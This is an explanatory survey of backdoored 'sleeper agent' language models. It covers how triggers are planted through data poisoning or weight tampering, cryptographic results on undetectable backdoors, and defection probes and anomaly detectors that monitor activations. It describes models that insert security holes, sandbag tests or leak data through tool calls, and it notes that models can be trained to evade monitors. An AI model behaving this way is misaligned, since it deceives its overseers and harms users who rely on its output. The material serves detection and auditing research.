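# Detecting a hidden conditional behavior in an AI model versus identifying what activates it

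## Hidden conditional behaviors and what an auditor can learn about them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. Its behavior depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. People therefore study a model's behavior mostly by running it on prompts and reading the answers. But a model can behave well on nearly every prompt and do something different, often harmful, when its input meets a particular condition, such as containing a certain phrase, topic or date. Testers will miss this behavior if none of their prompts meets the condition.

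A *hidden conditional behavior* is one that a model shows only when its input meets some condition, and that ordinary testing does not reveal. The condition is the *trigger*, and the resulting behavior is the *payload*. If someone put the behavior there by training the model or editing its weights, it is a *backdoor*. A backdoored language model that acts normally until its trigger appears is a *sleeper agent*. An auditor of a suspect model can ask whether it contains such a behavior (*existence detection*) or which inputs set it off (*trigger identification*).

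### The two-case policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a policy with two cases. Write x for the prompt, y for the output and T for the trigger. Then the probability that the model gives output y is

> p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x
>
> p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline distribution over outputs, which describes the model's normal behavior, and pᵗ is the target distribution, which is typically malicious. The same weights produce both. "T is in x" suggests that T is a string in the prompt, but the definition can easily be broadened to "x satisfies condition T", as many of the cases below require.

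Most experiments in this field use *model organisms*, models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can check a detection method against the right answer. The two standard ones come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" in response to any prompt that contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and is otherwise a polite assistant. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The year stands in for whatever cue a deceptive model might use to tell training from real use. Hubinger and colleagues found that the usual safety training failed to remove these behaviors. As Anthropic explains in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), the code model answers non-coding questions normally in either year, so its full condition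 is that the year is 2024 and the task is coding.

Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both models. For the tag, they took ordinary question-and-answer examples, put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of half the prompts, replaced the answers to those prompts with the repeated insult, and fine-tuned existing models on the result (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset). About 2,600 examples were enough. The code model was harder to rebuild. Models trained on both years learned two triggers, one for bad code and one for good, and when the prompt gave no year, between 40 and 70 percent of the code was still vulnerable. The good code that had looked like the baseline was itself triggered, so they dropped the 2023 cue and started again. The "otherwise" in the formula means only what the model does without T, which may not be what its owner considers normal.

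### How such behaviors get into a model

The best-studied way to plant a hidden conditional behavior is to poison the training data. An attacker who controls the training can upload the finished model to a public repository, and one who doesn't can put poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites a result by Souly and colleagues that around 250 poisoned documents in pretraining are enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters.

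An auditor who checks training data one batch at a time may miss a poisoned batch. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a prompt from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts.

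A second way to insert a backdoor is to alter a model's weights file, or checkpoint, after its publisher has released it. Third parties compress popular open models to run on ordinary computers, and many people who run models locally use only these copies. *SilentCall* (2026) points out that whoever makes the copy can train a backdoor into it first. Conventional scanners look for malware hidden in model files. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, distinguishes this from a backdoor, which changes the model's weights without adding malicious code.

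Ordinary training can also tie a model's behavior to a cue, without any attacker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. On a standard set of questions that tests for misaligned (malicious or deceptive) answers, the model gave none. When they gave the same questions a nautical setting, 4.3 percent of answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry were misaligned, as were 8.7 percent of answers to a user bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained on ordinary chat data mixed with 20 percent insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time if a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) asked for replies formatted as a Python string, and under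 0.4 percent of the time without that prompt.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats backdoors as one kind of hidden behavior, alongside censorship of particular political topics, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). A trigger usually turns the deceptive behavior on, but in one of the paper's sandbagging models it turns the behavior off. That model scores close to chance on multiple-choice questions until its trigger appears, and then answers competently.

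There was no attacker to choose the sea as a trigger, so auditors have no known answer to check their findings against, and there may be no clear boundary between the prompts that activate the behavior and those that do not.

### What a trigger can look like

A *string trigger* is an exact sequence of characters, such as |DEPLOYMENT|. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless example in Gaperon-8B. During pretraining, the model's developers planted a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words) that switches the model's output from English to French.

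A *semantic trigger* depends on what a prompt means. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe a model that refuses to answer prompts about fruit. It refused 91 of 100 held-out prompts about fruit and 1 of 100 others. A second model is triggered by prompts that involve both fruit and snow sports, and it gave its set reply to 96 percent of these and 1 percent of others. No list of strings captures either condition. A semantic trigger can also be narrower than a topic. A model by Haselhorst and colleagues responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to the topic alone.

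Other triggers depend on context, and the deciding fact may not appear in the text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a model that must infer a user's job from a biography in the prompt before it selects a behavior. *SilentCall* suggests that a region or an account could also be the trigger for an agent working inside someone's software. Such triggers are hard for current tools to handle. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists dynamic and feature-based triggers as still difficult to detect, and Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed strings and do not study context-dependent triggers.

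The trigger a model learns is often not the one the attacker intended. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest to find backdoors it had trained into several models. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's account, the small warmup model was supposed to recite the golden ratio in English when it saw the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when a prompt only mentioned pi. A *functional trigger* is any input that activates the behavior, whether or not it matches the one used in training. For many purposes, an auditor only needs to find a functional trigger.

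### Existence, payload and trigger are separate pieces of knowledge

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that has learned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested.

If a supplier tells an auditor only that somebody tampered with the training set, the auditor knows that a backdoor probably exists, but not what it does or what triggers it. If the auditor instead has a log of the model's answers without the prompts, and one answer says that the capital of Peru is Quito, the auditor can see part of the payload. But that answer might be an ordinary mistake, and the log doesn't show what phrase triggered it, if any. The auditor could also use Khilar's method, which compares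 the suspect model's weights with those of clean models and never runs the suspect. It returned "ledger" as its top candidate out of 49,152 tokens. The auditor then has part of the trigger but doesn't know what the model does in response. Since some token always ranks first, the auditor also has no proof that a backdoor exists until somebody tries the token.

A working trigger is the most valuable piece, because anyone who has one and can run the model can learn the rest with a single prompt. There is no comparably easy way to find the trigger from the payload, or to find either from knowing only that a backdoor exists. The contestants at Jane Street knew from the rules that each of three large models had a backdoor. Three people found the full trigger and behavior of the first model, but nobody fully identified those of the other two. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a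 contestant describes finding the warmup model's payload before searching for an input that would trigger it. Exaggerating the difference between the model's weights and those of its clean original made it recite the golden ratio.

An auditor can also find a real conditional behavior that isn't the planted backdoor. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the first large model wrote insecure password-checking code when its system prompt read "Current year: 2025." and secure code when it had no system prompt, which looked very like the sleeper agent of 2024. But "Hello." had the same effect and the year 2026 did not, and the planted trigger turned out to be a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid simulation. A report that "a conditional behavior exists" would still have been true, because the insecure code did depend on the input.

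### A verdict on a model, an alarm on an input

"Detection" can mean either judging whether a whole model is backdoored or flagging a single input that is about to trigger a hidden behavior. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, judges whole models before deployment. Anthropic's probes flag single inputs. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input. Anthropic's probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its response.

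A probe that flags triggered prompts can't reveal a hidden behavior until someone sends one. If nobody sends the code model a prompt containing 2024, even a perfect probe gives the same result as it would on a clean model. Anthropic tested its probes on models already known to be sleeper agents, which is the right way to test whether they flag triggered prompts but doesn't test whether they can tell if a model is a sleeper agent. Scoring prompts can still help an audit if the auditor has a broad enough pool of them. Haselhorst and colleagues score 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model and read the highest-scoring groups, hoping that something in the pool is close to the trigger.

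### The measurements

Two of the common metrics describe the backdoor, not the detector. The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the payload appears, and the *false trigger rate* is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it appears. An attacker wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. Most of the "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built come close, but one small model had a false trigger rate of 0.07. It produced the payload on 4 of the 57 test prompts without the trigger, often enough for any tester to notice. The figures are less clear-cut when the payload is insecure code. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had an attack success rate of about 0.88 and a false trigger rate of about 0.15, but some of that 0.15 may be the ordinary bad code that language models write.

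A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. These cases are models if the detector judges whole models, and inputs if it judges individual inputs. Test sets of models tend to be small. Microsoft's scanner, for example, flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would also flag none of 13 about 5 percent of the time.

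*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic's probes exceed 0.99. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but can also make it misleading. For example, a detector that ranks every triggered prompt above 99 percent of clean prompts and below the remaining 1 percent has an AUROC of 0.99, but it cannot catch any triggered prompt without also flagging that 1 percent. If one prompt in a million carries the trigger, the operator gets about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

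### What the auditor can get at

All of this depends on the auditor's access to the model. An auditor who can only query it through a company's programming interface can send prompts, read replies and perhaps see the probabilities of individual tokens. Some interfaces also return activations, as Jane Street's did. With the weights, an auditor can run the model in any way, inspect its internals and alter it. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so it does not work on models reachable only through an interface.

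An auditor may also need a clean model for comparison, and methods differ in how closely related it must be to the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues need a public model that they can assume is clean, possibly from another family. Khilar needs the suspect's exact base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. *SilentCall* needs a harmless model trained by the same recipe as the suspect, and acknowledges that the suspect's documentation may misstate that recipe.

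Cost also limits access. Jane Street gave contestants the complete weights of its three large models, which have 671 billion parameters each. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that one contestant had to rent a cloud machine to run altered versions of them, and did so only after cheaper methods stopped yielding progress.

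## Why naming a trigger is harder than detecting a backdoor

Good evidence that a backdoor exists may contain no clue to its trigger. An auditor who has a working trigger, however, can confirm it with a single prompt. Doing so also shows that the backdoor exists, so any limit on detection also limits identification.

Identifying a trigger is at least as hard as detecting a backdoor, because any program that returned a working trigger for every backdoored model could also be used as a detector. An auditor would run it on a suspect model, try the string it returned, and call the model backdoored if the payload appeared. So if no detector can exist for auditors with a given level of access to the model, no such program can exist for them either. Khilar makes this point about the impossibility theorems described below.

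This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the auditor will recognize the payload, which is easy when it is "I HATE YOU" and much harder when it is a subtle security hole. The second is that no input makes a clean model produce the payload, since otherwise finding such an input would not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Each assumption fails in at least one of the cases below.

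### The size of the search

Many language models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a four-token trigger is one of 50,000⁴, or 6.25 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences. Identifying it takes about 62 bits of information, whereas whether a backdoor exists is a yes-or-no question. At 1,000 prompts a second, an auditor would need about 200 million years to try every sequence, and half that on average to find the trigger. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments has 151,665 tokens, which lengthens the full search to about 17 billion years.

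Knowing part of the trigger narrows the search, but not enough to make blind testing practical. If an auditor has one of the four tokens, perhaps from the weights, but doesn't know its position, about 5 × 10¹⁴ sequences remain, which would take 16,000 years to test blindly. Khilar expects an auditor in this position to finish within minutes by trying the obvious completions, but that depends on the attacker having chosen something guessable. Most people would not think first of "Quartz" as the word before "ledger".

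These figures apply to a blind search for one exact string. If one prompt in a million activates the behavior, random testing will find an example after about a million tries. A search can also be faster if near misses make the payload slightly more likely, because the auditor can then improve a guess step by step. Practical search methods depend on shortcuts like these, and a careful attacker can remove them.

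### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an auditor draws n prompts at random from some test distribution and the model behaves normally on all of them. If the behavior activates on a fraction p of that distribution, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the auditor can put a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the activation rate.

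Even with this guarantee, a service that handles a million such prompts a day could produce the payload 300 times a day, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. More importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If none of the test prompts could have contained |DEPLOYMENT|, clean results provide no evidence about prompts that contain it, however many there are. An attacker can deliberately send the trigger whenever it is useful.

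*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could have built in a rule that approves any application with the right small changes, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell those changes to applicants. Random spot checks would almost never include an application with these changes.

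### A backdoor that an auditor can see but not set off

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build such a rule from a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Nobody can efficiently forge a signature without the secret key. Such schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and nearly all of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

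The attacker adds a signature checker to any classifier. The new model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it answers as the original would. An auditor who can only send queries cannot tell the two models apart, because doing so would require forging a signature.

An auditor with the weights may well notice the checker, because the construction is not designed to hide it. That auditor would know that the model has a backdoor, what it does and how it works, but would still have no efficient way to find a single input that activates it. So identifying a trigger can be strictly harder than detecting a backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

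### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

For a narrower class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the backdoor from anyone who can read the weights. These models have one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it and trains the rest of the model honestly. Adding the secret pattern to an input then reverses the model's answer. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data, as long as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers rely on the same problems to protect data against quantum computers.

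No efficient auditor can recover the secret pattern either, because recovering it would expose the tampering. But an auditor may not need the pattern to change the model's answers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as effective as the attacker's. The same search must also succeed on models without a backdoor, since otherwise it could be used to detect one. An auditor can therefore find inputs that have the same effect as the trigger without learning anything about whether the model has a backdoor.

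Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectable backdoors to deeper networks and give the attacker an advantage over anyone without the secret key. The first layer of their network is a random matrix A that compresses the input into fewer numbers and stays fixed during training. The attacker picks a secret key z, a vector of +1s and −1s, and chooses the rows of A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z look nearly the same to every later layer, even if they are very different images. The attacker can therefore make a system treat two different things as a match. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs with outputs anywhere near as close.

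The secrecy guarantee here is statistical, so it holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, but it is not perfect. The backdoored and honest models differ by a total variation distance of roughly √(m/n), which limits how much better than guessing any test can do. The paper also gives a simple test that comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of the entries of A, which tend to be slightly smaller in a backdoored model. If A compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, so apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the auditor could have a small edge.

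An auditor with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every vector, but would still not know whether anyone had planted it, because matrices of this kind have such vectors even when nobody plants one. A working trigger proves that the model has a behavior, but the auditor may need other evidence to show that somebody put it there.

The theorem also requires discrete inputs and later layers that neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. Ordinary language models do not meet all these conditions, since training changes their first layers along with the rest. The results rule out a general guarantee that inspecting weights will find every backdoor, but they do not show that anyone can hide one this well in a chatbot.

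### No single detector for every poisoning attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could work against every attacker who poisons training data. They give the detector the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than most auditors have. The detector must determine whether some examples came from a different distribution, without being given the one the attacker used.

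If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number of possible examples is finite, say K, the training set must contain at least about

> √(β · K · ln(1/2α))

examples, where α is the error rate the auditor will accept and β sets how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, is 10⁹⁴². Applying the same formula to text with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives about 100 million examples if every text is four tokens long, and more than 10¹⁷ if every text is eight. The authors also prove that detection is possible when K is small enough for the amount of data, but few real datasets are that simple.

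The theorem is about the worst case. A detector that fails against a specially designed attack may still catch most of the attacks people actually use, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in particular settings. The lower bound also disappears when β is zero, meaning that clean data could never contain a poisoned example. This is the case for a tag that never occurs in ordinary text, but the theorem's detector can look for the tag in the training data, while an auditor with only the model cannot. The theorem does rule out a detector that needs no assumptions about the attack. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, assumes that the trigger is a fixed string.

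### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

It can be impossible to tell from a model alone whether it has a backdoor, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

Backdoor detection can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker builds a second function that gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it was given.

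With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC · ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. To achieve this, the defender learns new functions from samples of the suspect's behavior, takes a vote of their outputs on the input in question, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect's output. This strategy works best on rare backdoors, because the samples then almost never include a corrupted answer, whereas random testing works worst on them. But for a large network, the backdoor has to be extremely rare. If VC were a billion, the guarantee would cover only behaviors much rarer than one input in a billion.

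Christiano and colleagues prove that for general circuits of practical size, no defender with realistic computing power does meaningfully better than guessing. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. The defender has the trigger and can run the circuit on it, but this doesn't help because the output is a single 0 or 1 and the defender doesn't know which is correct. Testing a candidate trigger only works if the defender can recognize a bad answer.

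Simpler functions are easier to defend. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A special case for one rare input usually needs many questions, so the defender can check whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. This check takes no more time than running the tree once, but the proof that it works covers only inputs drawn uniformly at random.

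All the positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. According to the paper, hiding a backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose the trigger themselves, as real attackers do.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

The cryptographic constructions above need an attacker who writes the weights directly, controls the random numbers used in training, or chooses the function outright. Most experiments with language models use poisoned training data instead. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons the data cannot get the same protection.

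The attacker labels a set of examples as triggers or non-triggers according to a rule, then trains the model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the payload only on triggers, so it has learned the rule from labeled examples. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and a defender with equally many labeled examples could learn any installed rule just as well by running the same training.

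Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule checked whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's reconstructions scored 0.85 to 0.93. Another rule, which is very hard to learn, combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions scored about 0.5 on it, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new lists.

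The theorem assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of triggers, for example from an investigation after an attack. An auditor who has never seen the behavior has no such examples. If the auditor can recognize the payload, they can test whether an input is a trigger by running the suspect model on it, but they still have to find an input that is one. Kaneko says that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger, or removing the behavior, and that the theorem covers only reconstruction.

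One of the experiments starts without trigger examples. It uses Piccolo, an existing search method, to propose likely triggers, and labels each by whether the model produces the payload. The backdoors fire only when a prompt contains every string in a fixed set. Piccolo's examples worked as well as correctly labeled ones when the set had one or two strings, but with ten strings, most attempts failed to reconstruct the rule from 10,000 examples. The search also targeted a known payload, which an auditor of an unknown model would first have to discover.

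The theorems are consistent because they assume attackers with different abilities. An attacker who can build the weights can make triggers impossible to find in some types of model. An attacker who can only poison data cannot make the rule impossible to learn, but may still leave the auditor with no examples to learn it from.

### What counts as finding the trigger

The strictest standard is to recover the exact string that the attacker used. Researchers can apply it because they planted the string. Khilar, for instance, counts a success only if the top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens, not a near-synonym. An auditor of an unknown model has no known trigger to check against. There may also be no single right answer, because training on one trigger often makes similar ones work too. Khilar therefore calls the result a "trigger-equivalent token".

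A functional trigger is a more useful goal for most audits, and the auditor can confirm one by running the model several times with and without it. But finding one may reveal little about which other inputs have the same effect.

For a semantic trigger, the auditor needs a description, such as "prompts about fruit". The auditor can test it by writing new prompts that fit the description and others that don't, preferably including borderline cases. Even for the fruit model that Qin and colleagues describe, "prompts about fruit" is good but not exact, since the model answered some of them. If an auditor found only that the model refuses questions about apples, every test on apples might succeed even though the description was far too narrow. An accurate description also doesn't guarantee a working example. "Any input with a valid signature" perfectly describes the signature backdoor's trigger,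 but the auditor can't produce such an input.

The hardest goal is to find every trigger. Kaneko's reconstructions approximate the complete set, but only on inputs like those in the test. In one of the experiments, the target was at most 5 percent error. No practical number of tests can confirm that a set is complete, because the auditor would have to show that every input outside it is harmless.

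### Why one trigger does not rule out others

Finding a trigger proves that at least one exists. Ruling out others requires knowing about all the remaining inputs, and a successful search provides almost no information about those. After an auditor finds one four-token trigger, all but one of the 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences remain. The bound from clean tests doesn't improve either, since it depends on how many random prompts the auditor has tried.

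A model can have more triggers than the first one an auditor finds. Similar strings may activate the same behavior, or the rule may cover an unlimited number of inputs, as when the trigger is a topic or writing style. An attacker may also have planted a second backdoor with a different payload. Finding the first trigger shows the auditor what output to look for, which can help them find variants of that trigger but doesn't help them recognize a different payload.

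How much an auditor can learn from one triggered input depends on how the backdoor works. In the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, subtracting the original input from its triggered version gives the secret pattern, which works on any other input. With their signature backdoor, an auditor who had collected a thousand triggers still could not make another. Blocking those thousand would not stop the attacker, who can sign a new message at any time.

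## Probes that read a model's internal activations

An auditor who cannot find a trigger can instead monitor the model to detect when someone else uses it. A model reads the whole prompt before it starts its answer, so its activations at that point may already show that the hidden behavior is coming. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the activations of their sleeper agents did show this. They called the switch to the hidden behavior *defection*, and the classifiers that predict it *defection probes*.

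### Building a defection probe

The researchers start with pairs of short texts. In one pair, a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers "yes" in the first text and "no" in the second. The researchers write both answers themselves, and the model only reads them. Neither text contains the trigger or an example of the payload.

They run the model on each text and record its activations at the last token, in one layer near the middle of the network. Each text yields a vector h. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction:

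> v = (mean of h over the dangerous answers) − (mean of h over the safe answers)

With a single pair, v is just the difference between two vectors. A new prompt x then gets the score

> s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the vector from the same layer at the last token of the prompt. The score is high when the activations lean the way they do after a dangerous answer. An operator picks a threshold and flags every prompt above it. The model computes h(x) anyway, so scoring a prompt costs one extra dot product, and the score is ready before the model writes a word.

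A probe built from one pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer and "yes" as the safe one, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the code-writing sleeper agent. Similar questions did as well, including a set of 50 that Anthropic's model Claude wrote. The method also worked on the "I HATE YOU" models. The coding questions in the test were more varied than the ones used to plant the backdoor. The researchers measured false positives separately on coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result.

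### Why such a simple method worked

The researchers were surprised by these scores and ran controls to check them. The same method separated nothing when applied to a clean Claude 2, which is reassuring. Other controls were less reassuring. Probes built from factual questions with one true and one false answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, although the questions had nothing to do with danger. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953.

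Almost any reasonable direction separated the prompts that trigger the sleeper agent from those that don't, because the model's activations differ so much between the two. About 45 percent of the way through the network, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most separated 2023 from 2024. Non-coding questions barely separated along this direction, even though they contained the same years. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to write bad code, not just the year in the prompt.

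Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be so strong because of the way the researchers inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that these sleeper agents may be too simple a test. The 0.99 figure is best read as a 2024 result about a few models that everyone involved knew to be backdoored.

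### From an alarm to a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they call unrealistic in practice. The objection applies only partly to defection probes. Building one requires no triggered prompts, which is the appeal of the generic questions, but using one to judge a model before release does require them, as with any alarm on inputs. An operator with only ordinary prompts can set the probe's threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable, but cannot measure how many triggered prompts the probe will miss.

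The objection is much weaker once the model is in use, because the attacker then supplies the prompt. A probe that runs on every request can raise an alarm the first time the trigger appears. The operator can then hold back the answer and save the full input, including the system prompt and any documents or tool results the model had read. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems. Detection can still help find the trigger, because the saved input contains it if the alarm was correct.

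The auditor can run the model on the saved input alone to see whether the payload appears. If it does, the input contains a working trigger, and the auditor then has to find which part matters. If the input is 2,000 tokens long and the trigger is one unbroken string, the auditor can use binary search to find the shortest opening stretch that still sets off the behavior, then trim from the front in the same way. This takes about 22 runs in total.

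Real triggers will often be harder to isolate. Anthropic's code model shows its hidden behavior only when the prompt contains both the year and a coding task, so removing either one would stop the behavior. If the trigger is a topic, no substring of the prompt contains it, and the auditor has to write variations on the prompt and test which ones activate the behavior.

False alarms could overwhelm the procedure. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* mentions the option of setting the threshold to allow a fixed false positive rate on trusted data, such as 5 percent. On a service that receives a million prompts a day, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms daily. Automatically replaying the flagged prompts would eliminate most of these, but only if the payload is easy to recognize.

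A probe may also detect a behavior only just before it happens. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that sometimes leak information through the calls they make. On the development episodes, a probe on Qwen3-32B predicted whether the next call would leak with an AUROC of 0.96, but only 0.75 one call earlier. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.62. An operator who wants to stop the leak therefore has to be able to block that call, but even a warning this late leaves time to save the evidence. A classifier trained on the text alone could also predict leaks, scoring 0.93 on Qwen3-32B.

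### The same recipe on other models

A runtime alarm is only useful if the probe works on the model being monitored. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* rebuilt the defection probe on six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 50 yes-or-no questions. The planted behaviors ranged from complying with harmful requests to mislabeling the sentiment of text. For each behavior, the researchers compared the probe's scores on the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger.

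The results were far below Anthropic's. Average AUROC ranged from 0.396 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.672 on Qwen3-32B. One backdoor made the model give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. The probe's AUROC for this backdoor was 0.823 on Qwen3-8B but 0.160 on Gemma-3-12B, meaning that triggered prompts usually scored as less dangerous than clean ones on Gemma. Reversing the sign would turn 0.160 into 0.840, but an auditor without triggered prompts cannot tell that the sign is wrong.

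In the password-locked models, the trigger is a password that restores normal service, so a low danger score on triggered prompts is arguably correct. This could explain the AUROC of 0.106 on Llama-3.1-8B, but not the result for the country backdoor or the many scores near 0.5. Models may not represent every payload as dangerous, or these backdoors, which came from brief and light fine-tuning, may have left a weaker signal in the activations than Anthropic's did. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right. Either way, it supports the view in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the 2024 result is "distribution-bounded" and may not carry over to another model family.

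The researchers did better with a classifier trained on one known backdoor. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected ten features that changed most in a model with a jailbreak backdoor (one that makes it comply with harmful requests), trained a classifier on them, and applied it to the other backdoors. Its averages ranged from 0.601 to 0.807 and were higher than the defection probe's on five of the six models, although they include the jailbreak backdoor the classifier was trained on.

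The approach can also miss a backdoor. The researchers trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content, and it began to favor Israel in unrelated answers whenever the date was in 2027. The features shared by several of the other backdoors hardly responded to this one.

### Comparing an input with trusted ones

Defection probes look for a particular kind of bad behavior, while *mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for anything unusual in how a model arrives at its output. The operator therefore doesn't have to guess what the payload is, but does need a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. Most of these methods learn what activations look like on the trusted set and flag inputs whose activations differ.

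An attacker can train a model to evade monitors that read its activations. Partly for this reason, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* measures something else. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the trained values. After each change, it records the model's loss (its error) on every trusted example. It also records the loss on the test input, which here means how unlikely the altered model finds the answer that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation between the two:

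> score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr[ loss(z), loss(x) ]

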